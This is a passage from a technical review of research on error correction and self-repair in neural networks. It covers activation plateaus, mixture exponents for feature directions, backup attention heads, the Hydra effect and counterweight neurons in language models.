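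Borobia and colleagues compared the two losses in 400 small networks. They calculated how many features can be active at once before some feature becomes unreadable, in the sense that no weighted sum with a threshold can detect it in every combination. A feature is readable as long as the number of active features stays below the limit. These are the limits for the worst feature in networks with twice as many features as neurons:

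| Neurons | Trained on fourth power | Untrained random code | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

Training on the fourth power raised the limit by one to two active features over a random code. The relative advantage shrank from 42 percent at 50 neurons to 18 percent at 400, so a random code provides most of the capacity.

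*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a similar code in a network with a different task. The network receives a few tokens with random positive strengths and must give those tokens equal probability and all others zero. Training assigned each token a sparse, apparently random set of positions. The hidden layer brings the active positions to nearly the same level, which removes differences caused by the strengths and by overlaps. This resembles the rounding in the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

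A Bloom filter stores a set compactly by marking several positions for each member, and it accepts an item only if all of that item's positions are marked. It sometimes accepts a non-member whose positions were all marked by other members, and Gibson's network made the same mistake. The network gave distinctly less probability to tokens with all but one of their positions marked than to full matches. In such a network, each token is spread over many positions but depends on every one of them, so switching off one position would probably demote every token that uses it.

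Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the pairwise AND task of Hänni and colleagues and found dense circuits, so training does not always produce sparse codewords.

### How much damage the codewords tolerate

Two codewords of six neurons that share one neuron differ in 10 positions, because each has five neurons that the other lacks. In an ordinary code with a minimum distance of 10, a decoder could recover from any nine erasures or any four errors, but this guarantee does not hold for the 50-neuron network.

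One reason is that the network also has to represent the absence of any active feature, which it does by keeping its neurons silent. A codeword of six active neurons differs from silence in only six positions. Features can also be active together, and if other features already activate some of those six neurons, even fewer positions show whether that codeword's feature is present.

The other reason is that the values are graded and the decoder is linear. The network outputs only about 0.81 times a feature's value, which reduces false signals on the other outputs. An input of 0.9 therefore gives about 0.73. If six neurons contribute equally and one is lost, the output drops to 0.61, which is also what the intact network returns for an input of 0.75. A decoder that compared the neurons could detect that five of them fit an input of 0.9 while the sixth is inactive, and could restore the missing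 part. A linear decoder only adds up the contributions it receives, so losing a neuron removes its share of the output. The error grows steadily with the damage, with no threshold below which it disappears.

Borobia and colleagues prove that a linear rule can separate active from inactive features with a fixed safety margin only if active features have some minimum strength. This holds for every code of this kind whose features take graded values.

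Spreading a feature over more neurons reduces interference. If two codewords share one neuron, the false signal is roughly half as strong as the real one when each codeword has two neurons, but only a sixth as strong when each has six. Less interference is enough to explain the codewords without any pressure to survive damage. The network has only one hidden layer, so no later layer could correct the activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not remove neurons to see whether the network would recover, and they leave open whether correction layers would appear in deeper networks.

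Noise can even have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment by Linda, adding noise to the inputs made a network use far fewer neurons for each small circuit. Linda and Phil plausibly suggest that this happened because fewer neurons let less noise through to the output. The network was trained on squared error, which did not reward keeping circuits spread out. Another loss might have led to a compromise between spreading them out and limiting noise.

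### A false positive in an earlier version

An earlier model trained on the same task seemed to compute in superposition too. It also had 50 neurons for 100 ReLUs, and its loss was lower than it could have achieved by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the lower loss to a different cause.

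The earlier model sent its inputs to the output along a direct path as well as through the neurons. It represented the inputs as slightly overlapping directions, so a small amount of each input was added to the outputs for other inputs. This changed the task from computing ReLU(**x**) to ReLU(**x**) + *M***x**, where the matrix *M* mixes the inputs. The neurons could lower the loss by fitting the extra term, without computing more ReLUs.

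Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of *M* and found that the improvement was greater when *M* was larger and vanished without *M*. A solution they derived from *M* alone also reproduced the general pattern of the model's losses but did not match the trained model completely.

The later network has no direct path, so its low loss cannot come from such a mixture. But removing the path was not enough to produce a shared code, because the network still ignored half of the functions under squared error. Low loss is weak evidence for a code if something else in the setup could also have caused it. The evidence for the later network is stronger because the codeword swap and the rebuilt networks test the mechanism directly.

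### Autoencoders trained with dropout

In larger networks, where codewords are hard to find in the weights, Marshall and Kirchner look for redundancy in the statistics of the activations. They record a layer's activations on many images and compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If five neurons each have variance 1, the eigenvalues are all 1 when the neurons are independent, and 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0 when they all carry the same value. An ideal linear code for several values produces a step, with a few large eigenvalues followed by zeros, because the activations stay within the part of the space that contains codewords.

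In autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, higher dropout during training generally made the eigenvalues fall off faster. The decline was smooth in the early layers at every dropout rate, but more step-like in the middle and late layers, especially at high dropout. With higher dropout, random combinations of a layer's activations also accounted for more of the variation in the input, as expected if dropout makes a network spread information more widely.

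The experiment supports the idea that noise during training increases redundancy, but a step in the eigenvalues does not prove that the network has learned an error-correcting code. If two of five neurons carry independent values and the other three are always silent, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, yet losing either active neuron destroys the value it carries. An error-correcting code can also produce no step. With random messages, any two of the seven bits in the Hamming code are uncorrelated, so all seven eigenvalues are equal.

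Marshall and Kirchner did not identify the code their autoencoders used. The steps were less sharp than a linear code would produce, and they suspect the code is partly nonlinear. They also found that the eigenvalues of the language model GPT-2 XL fell off slowly in every layer, so by this measure its activations have little linear redundancy.

### Repetition in networks that add

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* studies networks that add two numbers *a* and *b* and keep the remainder after division by *n*. The neurons learn waves of a few different frequencies. A wave of frequency *f* gives each possible answer *k* a score of cos(2π*f*(*k* − *a* − *b*)/*n*), which is 1 for the right answer. The paper models the network's final score for *k* as the sum of these scores over all the frequencies the network has learned.

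If *n* is 59 and the network uses only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.994, so a very small disturbance could change the result. If it also uses frequency 14, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.86. That margin of 0.14 is about 25 times the margin with frequency 1 alone. The scheme resembles the grid-cell code of Zlokapa and colleagues. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

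Deeper networks learned fewer frequencies but achieved lower losses and larger margins. The paper attributes this to the second layer, which repeats part of the first layer's computation and so raises the right answer's score. It suggests, but does not prove, that this score grows in proportion to the number of layers and that the scores of wrong answers grow less.

A larger margin protects the answer against disturbances in the final scores. But an exact repetition would multiply right and wrong scores alike, which larger weights could also do. To work as an error-correcting code, the second computation would have to remain useful when the first is damaged. The paper's damage tests do not settle this, because they target groups of neurons with related frequencies in one network and do not compare the layers. In these tests, random changes of around 25 percent to a group's weights hardly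 affected the loss, and removing some groups of four neurons made little difference to accuracy.

A network can also tolerate the loss of parts that contributed little. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network on modular addition and replaced more than 90 percent of the dimensions that represent its input numbers with their averages. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 94 percent. When they removed just the other dimensions, which carry the sine and cosine waves, accuracy fell to 3 percent. The large group of dimensions was therefore mostly unnecessary and could not back up the small one.

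### Interference that helps

Most toy models use independent features, so interference between them is noise. Words in real text are correlated, and Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can be useful. They trained autoencoders to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. The networks gave similar directions to words that often occur together, so "December" strengthens the signal for "Christmas" when both are present.

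The word "Beatles" is too rare to get a nearly independent direction. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In 81 percent of the passages that contained it, interference from the other words improved the reconstruction. In similar passages without "Beatles", this interference could produce a false signal for the word, which the network suppressed with a negative bias and a ReLU.

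Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours the helpful kind of interference. A network that gives 10,000 words separate full-strength signals and filters out the interference needs a total squared weight of about 10,000, while one that uses correlations between the words to compress them into 1,000 dimensions needs only about 1,000. But correlations are not enough for every word. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout.

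The redundancy that restores "Beatles" comes from the text, much as a listener can fill in a missed word from the rest of a sentence, so the network does not need a second copy of the word or any check symbols. If an experimenter erased the direction for "Beatles" in such a network, related words might restore part of the signal, and the recovery could look like the result of an error-correcting code. Correlations also complicate the activation claim. A layer that removed all interference would make these reconstructions worse, so a useful correction has to keep the helpful signals from related features and suppress only the misleading ones.

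## Disturbing the activations of language models

Nobody can yet read a large language model's codewords from its weights, but researchers can test for error correction in its activations. They change a residual-stream vector partway through a forward pass and measure how much of the change remains in later layers. If those layers correct errors, a small change should fade and a large one should persist.

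### Activation plateaus

An activation plateau is a region around a normal activation in which small disturbances hardly change the activations of later layers. To find one, an experimenter runs a model on some text and rotates the last token's vector at an early layer by an angle α toward a chosen direction. The rotated vector is cos α **a** + sin α |**a**| **d**, where **a** is the original vector and **d** is a unit vector perpendicular to **a**. Rotation preserves the vector's length, so any effect comes from the change of direction. The remaining layers run on the rotated vector, and the experimenter compares the result with an undisturbed run. Repeating this with larger angles shows where the plateau ends.

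In the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activation vectors in GPT-2 small in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by two thirds of its length. When they started instead from an artificial vector drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

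Their explanation is that later layers suppress interference. A real activation might contain about a hundred active features out of some 20,000. A random disturbance adds a little to each of a great many features, so a layer that dampens small values would remove most of it. They also warn that the result might have a trivial explanation, since the experiment mainly shows that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally produces.

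Plateaus appear in trained models but not in untrained ones. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps from one prompt's activation to another's. One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". The output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Between prompts with similar meanings, it changed at a fairly even rate. The outputs of models with random weights also changed evenly, and the jumps became steeper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with the rotation method.

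*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter and their edges sharper as more layers separated the disturbance from the measurement. Freezing the attention blocks' outputs at their averages made little difference, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without LayerNorm, a step that rescales the vector before each block.

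This is less tidy than the construction by Hänni and colleagues, in which separate layers do the rounding, but many mild corrections can also produce a sharp threshold. Suppose each layer replaces a feature's value *x* with 3*x*² − 2*x*³. A value of 0.2 becomes 0.10 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.003 after three, while 0.8 rises to 0.90, 0.97 and 0.997. Over many layers, values between 0 and 0.5 approach 0, and values between 0.5 and 1 approach 1. A decoder should have such a threshold, but it must also treat features differently from noise.

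Heimersheim and Mendel tried to test this by disturbing real activations in the direction of other real activations. Such a disturbance should affect fewer features than a random one, but affect each of them more. These disturbances did leave the plateau sooner than random ones. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report that the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

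### Mixtures of two directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid part of this problem by comparing two directions with mixtures of the same two directions. They look for what they call feature-specific error correction, where later layers respond more to disturbances along features than along other directions.

They first needed candidate features. For gender, they took at least 30 pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" and averaged the differences in activations between the two prompts in each pair. They built 33 of these contrastive directions, 14 for concepts such as wealth and tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs of directions, they kept the 318 that were nearly perpendicular, because the method has to make each pair exactly perpendicular and would distort directions that overlap more.

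For each pair of directions, they rotate an activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward each direction and toward a range of mixtures of the two. They measure how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moves and take the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which this movement reaches a threshold. The threshold is half the maximum movement for the less responsive direction, so that both directions can reach it.

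The results form a curve. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of the two directions in a disturbance that just breaks the plateau, each divided by the amount that breaks it alone. (For a rotation, these amounts are proportional to the sine of the angle.) If the response follows the formula with exponent *p*, the points satisfy

*x*^*p* + *y*^*p* = 1.

For *p* = 2 this is a circle. For larger *p* it is a superellipse, which bulges toward the corners of a square and becomes the square as *p* goes to infinity. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and the plateau ends only when one of the two amounts reaches 1.

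An even mixture has *x* = *y*, so each is 2^(−1/*p*), and the disturbance's total length is √2 times that, or 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*). With *p* = 2 the length is 1, the same as for a single direction. With *p* = 2.4 it is about 1.06, so the mixture has to be 6 percent larger than a single direction to break the plateau. If each direction alone broke the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture would break it at about 32 degrees. For the square, the mixture would have to be 41 percent larger.

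Dividing by each direction's own breaking point accounts for some directions being much more sensitive than others. Without this division, a very sensitive direction paired with an insensitive one could look unusual even if the model responded to their mixtures normally. The exponent measures only whether mixtures have less effect than the two separate sensitivities predict.

### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

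When *p* = 2, disturbances with equal effects lie on an ellipsoid, which has only as many principal axes as the space has dimensions. This limits the number of features that *p* = 2 can single out.

For example, suppose a network represents four features as directions in three-dimensional space, pointing from the centre of a cube to four corners, no two of which share an edge. Suppose also that the network is equally sensitive to all four. For a disturbance of length 1, the squares of its projections onto the four directions add up to 4/3, whichever way it points. The network therefore responds equally to disturbances in every direction, and the feature directions do not stand out.

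With cubes instead of squares (*p* = 3), the sum is 1.11 along each of the four directions but only 0.77 halfway between any two of them, so all four features now stand out in a three-dimensional space.

The problem with *p* = 2 remains even if the network is more sensitive to some features than to others. Some mixtures of the features it is most sensitive to would then have more effect than the feature it is least sensitive to, so the network would let those mixtures through more easily than a real signal.

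### The measured exponents

The contrastive directions for wealth and gender gave an exponent of 2.40, and the measured points lay within about 1.2 percent of the fitted curve on average. Adding the two directions also changed the model's writing in a way that fit their meanings. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed the activation toward both poverty and femininity, the model continued an opening about meeting someone by making that person a homeless woman.

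The measurement was repeated with two other sets of candidate features, one from a sparse autoencoder and one from MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that searches without labelled examples for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and random differences. A random difference is an average over 30 pairs of unrelated texts. It is the strictest control because it resembles a contrastive direction in everything but meaning.

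| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |

The last column follows from the mean exponents and the formula for an even mixture, and shows a real but modest effect. Contrastive directions are clearly separate from all three controls. The MELBO result is weaker because its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with that of the random differences. MELBO also selects directions for their large effects, which alone could make them more sensitive than their mixtures.

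To check that the exponent depends on the directions themselves, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated 40 contrastive pairs toward random directions, and the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. They also repeated the contrastive measurement in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and many changes to the procedure, including different layers, thresholds, source texts and measures of the response. The finding therefore does not depend on a single model or procedural choice, although all six models are small by current standards.

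### A denoising network with known features

A language model's true features are unknown, so an exponent above 2 could be unrelated to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore tried the method on a small denoising network whose features are known exactly, taken from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026).

The network receives a list of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 numbers, two of which are 1 and the rest 0, with random noise added to all of them. It has to recover the clean list with only 1,024 neurons. Each neuron adds and subtracts a random selection of the inputs, then applies the function tanh³ to the total, which shrinks small totals and limits large ones. For example, it turns 0.2 into 0.008 and 2 into 0.90, so the total that is ten times as large has more than a hundred times the effect. The network then reads the list back through the same connections.

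Disturbances along the true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and the exponents were highest where the most features shared each neuron. In one network, a disturbance along a single feature ended the plateau at a size of about 4.2, compared with 4.7 for an even mixture of two features and 5.9 for a random direction. Rotating the directions away from the true features again lowered the exponent toward 2.

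The toy network shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists, but not that training produces it, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used random connections and tuned only their sparsity and two overall scales. They also attach little importance to the exact exponents, since tanh³ is an unusual choice and the network has only two layers.

Imperfect feature directions may lower the measured exponent. When the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent dropped from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6, close to the values from language models. The contrastive directions are only approximations, so the true exponents in language models could be considerably higher, but nobody has shown that this explains the low values.

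### Robustness without error correction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a more general robustness that models learn in training, without any mechanism for correcting interference. This would explain the plateaus, but not why contrastive directions have a higher exponent than random differences. If a model were equally robust in every direction, both exponents would be 2.

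Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that normal activations occupy a limited region of the space and later layers pull stray activations back toward it. Finlayson and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind. The pull could produce an exponent above 2 if moving toward one concept kept the activation within the region, while an equal move split between two concepts took it outside. The model would then resist the mixture more, even if it did not correct errors in individual features. Testing concepts that often occur together could help distinguish these explanations. If the pull is responsible, mixtures of these concepts should stay within the region and have exponents closer to 2. Error correction for individual features gives no obvious reason for such a difference.

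Some evidence favours the pull. Heimersheim and Mendel expected artificial activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features to have plateaus like real ones, since they would contain real features in a new combination. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested such activations and found that they did not. If later layers cleaned up each feature separately, a reasonable combination of features should have produced similar plateaus. However, the autoencoder's features may not be the ones GPT-2 uses, which could also explain the result.

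In *Subliminal Clocks* (2026), later layers seem to undo a change to a meaningful signal. The paper studies a diffusion language model, which writes text by refining a noisy draft in many steps, and an internal signal that tracks its progress through those steps. Researchers shifted this signal at layer 6 and followed it through later layers using probes, which are simple readouts trained on the activations. The model compensated for moderate shifts, but extreme ones left a lasting difference. This threshold resembles that of an error-correcting decoder, which fixes small errors but not large ones. However, feature-specific error correction should let a clear feature signal through, and here the later layers removed one. The model may have recomputed its progress from the draft, in which case the correction was based on the input rather than on a code in the activations.

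A disturbance can also appear to fade while its information survives elsewhere. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of ten sentences, added a concept vector to its activations on one of them, and had the model identify which one. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Yet the disturbance shrank exponentially along its original direction over the following layers.

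These results are compatible because attention heads had already passed on information about the disturbance. In a version with five sentences, all 32 heads in the layer after the injection shifted their attention most strongly toward the disturbed sentence. A measurement along the original direction cannot distinguish a disturbance that later layers have removed from one they have converted into another form, so the shrinking that Hahami and colleagues describe as recovery could be either. The same limit applies to any experiment that follows only one direction or one token.

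*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) separated a small set of directions in which activations vary most from the much larger remainder in 18 models. The remainder varied little between prompts and had only a weak direct connection to the next token, but interventions showed that text generation depended on it at every step. A mechanism that corrects disturbances therefore cannot simply discard everything outside the most variable directions, because it would also erase information that the model needs.

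The exponent is also an unreliable way to discover features. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximized it and found some with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that features need an exponent above 2, but that many other directions may have one too. This weakens the argument that, because the model treats these directions specially, it is correcting errors in its features. However, the difference between contrastive directions and the controls still needs an explanation.

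### Plateaus and stored knowledge

These experiments change activations on a single run and leave the weights unchanged, so they don't show how many places in the weights store a fact. They also don't show whether one attention head can take over from another, because every component keeps working.

Error correction in the activations does not necessarily protect a fact against editing. Suppose an edit causes an MLP to write a strong signal for "Rome" where it used to write one for "Paris". Later layers receive a clean signal for a real feature, and a decoder that preserves features should pass it on. The edit has replaced one valid codeword with another, so the received pattern contains no sign of an error.

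Plateaus could instead hide the effects of weak edits and make incomplete unlearning look complete. If an edit adds only a faint signal for the new answer, later layers might dampen it so that the edit has no visible effect. Unlearning might weaken the signal for a fact just enough for the same layers to suppress it. The fact would then disappear from the model's answers even though most of the weights behind it stayed the same, and a small further change could strengthen the signal enough for the fact to return.

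## Self-repair when single components are removed

Researchers test the component claim by ablating parts of a model. Often the model loses much less than the missing part used to contribute.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first detailed example comes from a simple language task, in which GPT-2 small should continue a text such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which attention heads produce this answer. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and they measured performance by the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

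Three heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages from sentences that contained unrelated names. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5 percent. They found that eight other heads were now supplying the name, and called them backup name movers.

The backups behaved in different ways before the ablation, so they were not spare copies of the name movers. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mainly copied the first mention of "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues thought it unlikely that training would select for perfectly redundant parts, but heads that do different jobs in ordinary text can overlap on one narrow task.

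Wang and colleagues also found two negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. These heads might reduce the model's confidence, and so its loss when it is wrong. The researchers guessed that GPT-2 has backup name movers because dropout trained it to tolerate broken parts.

### Direct effects and the Hydra effect

Dropout is not necessary for self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2, but it cannot explain the Chinchilla result.

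To measure self-repair, researchers compare two effects of the same ablation. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so if the final rescaling step is held fixed, each logit is also a sum with one term per component. A component's term is its direct effect. If nothing else changed when researchers removed the component, the logit would fall by exactly this amount. Self-repair is the difference between what happens and this prediction:

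self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model makes up for 60 percent of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

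Late MLPs also contributed to the recovery by lowering the logit of the model's preferred answer less after the ablation than they did in the intact model. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together reversed about 70 percent of the drop in that logit.

The amount of compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect removed. This does not show whether a backup switches on when a component fails or responds steadily in proportion to what is missing. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model of self-repair in which a second component does nothing while the first one works and supplies the entire missing amount when it fails. Its compensation would also be proportional across prompts, because it would supply more when more was missing. Researchers could distinguish these two kinds of response only by removing part of a signal, and these experiments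 always removed all of it.

### Rescaling and erasure

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John cover a narrow range of text, and removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of the models. Self-repair was common in the later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, it more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain these results, and they identified two that contribute to self-repair.

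The first is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then

change in the logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect.

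Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2 percent rescaling is enough to produce almost all the self-repair in the earlier example.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide only. Rescaling enlarges the logits of right and wrong answers alike. It is therefore not error correction, since it restores some of the measured score without recovering any of the information the head carried.

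The second mechanism is anti-erasure, the MLP response that McGrath and colleagues saw, now traced to individual neurons. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The measured self-repair is 0.7, although the neuron never helped produce the answer.

A few neurons often account for much of this self-repair. In the language model Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the last layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors for more than 16 percent of tokens.

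### Removing heads together

A backup head that does little in the intact model is hard to find by removing one head at a time. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation method therefore measures each head's importance both in the intact model and after removing a chosen set of primary heads. Each head's score is the increase in its importance.

The method was tested on the Mary-and-John task, with the three name movers as the primary set. Setting these heads to zero reduced the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. When the three name movers and the eight backups were each removed separately, the 11 reductions in the margin added up to 0.67. Removing all 11 together reduced the margin by 1.30, or 1.9 times as much. For random sets of the same size, the joint reduction was about equal to the sum of the separate ones.

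The direct effects on the margin show how much the remaining heads changed:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |

The backups added 0.567 to the correct name's margin before the ablation and tripled that contribution afterward, but slightly more than half of the compensation came from the other heads. Those heads' combined effect on the margin changed from negative to positive. They include the two negative name movers, so some of the change probably came from weaker suppression.

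Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941 at identifying the eight documented backup heads. This score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. The best standard importance score computed only from the intact model reached 0.665. However, only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were documented backups.

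To test whether the method was just finding heads that react to any disturbance, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They chose the 16 sets most similar to the name movers in the damage they caused, how far they shifted the model's output and their depth in the network. Using these sets as the primary heads gave scores of about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The result also does not depend on LayerNorm, since the score rose to 0.983 when the researchers held its divisors fixed.

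They then tested whether the backups' response matters. They removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be invisible in the intact model. Suppose the model's support for the correct answer is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*,

where *q* is 1 while the primary heads work and 0 after their removal, and *b* is the backup's activation, normally 1. While *q* is 1, the total is 1 whatever the value of *b*. Removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect, just as if it were not connected to the output. Once *q* is 0, the total equals *b*, and the backup provides all the support. Its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone therefore cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant component in the intact model.

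The real backup heads are easier to find when researchers know what to look for. Even in the intact model, they attended to the correct name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads, and ranking heads by this attention alone scored 0.96. Conditional co-ablation is more useful when researchers don't know what a backup looks like, but the evidence for it there is weaker. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of head, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to repair.

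### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues based their objection to the idea of backups mainly on tests of four 7-to-9-billion-parameter language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons along their scale λ, from +1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite verdict).

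At each setting, they measured how much another unit contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by replacing the unit's activation with its value on the matching statement of the opposite kind and recording how far the margin fell. The contribution *E* approximately followed a straight line:

*E* = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core neurons carry no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on that signal. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on, while one with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the signal weakens.

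A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, for example, has an own value of −0.393 and a γ of −0.398. In the intact model, it contributes −0.791 against the correct verdict. When the core signal is gone, it contributes −0.393, about half as much, and the difference would appear as self-repair in an ablation study.

Of the 81 units tested, 68 followed the law, meaning that the slope γ was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not apply to the rest of the model. The test also didn't require a good fit to a straight line, and some of the 68 follow one only loosely.

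To test the shape of the response, Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the contributions at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then predicted those at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 percent of a unit's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. But the new points lay between the old ones, where any smooth curve would predict fairly well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the straight line's squared error. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight, with a small but measurable bend. It levels off beyond λ = −1.

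They conclude that the units respond to the core signal in the same way before and after damage, so nothing new switches on. An ablation only reveals this response by changing the signal. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that replacing an activation with a similar one of opposite meaning changes the length of the residual stream less than removing a whole head does.

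Ahmad and colleagues also varied the signal from two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Of the ten heads in later layers that this could affect, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of the negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The slopes of the seven heads they classify as backups add up to only −0.32. Weaker suppression therefore mattered more in this experiment than help from the backups.

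### How a steady response can look like a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues describe backups that are dormant until the primary heads fail, while Ahmad and colleagues find units that respond the same way before and after damage. A short calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows that one unit can fit both descriptions, even though they seem to contradict each other.

In the intact model λ is 1, so a unit contributes own + γ. If own = −γ, this is zero. At any other level of the signal, the contribution is

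*E* = −γ + γλ = −γ(1 − λ).

A unit with a γ of −0.1 and an own value of 0.1 contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.05 when half the signal is gone and 0.1 when all of it is gone. Its contribution follows the same straight line throughout, but someone who compared only the intact model with the fully ablated one would conclude that a dormant backup had switched on.

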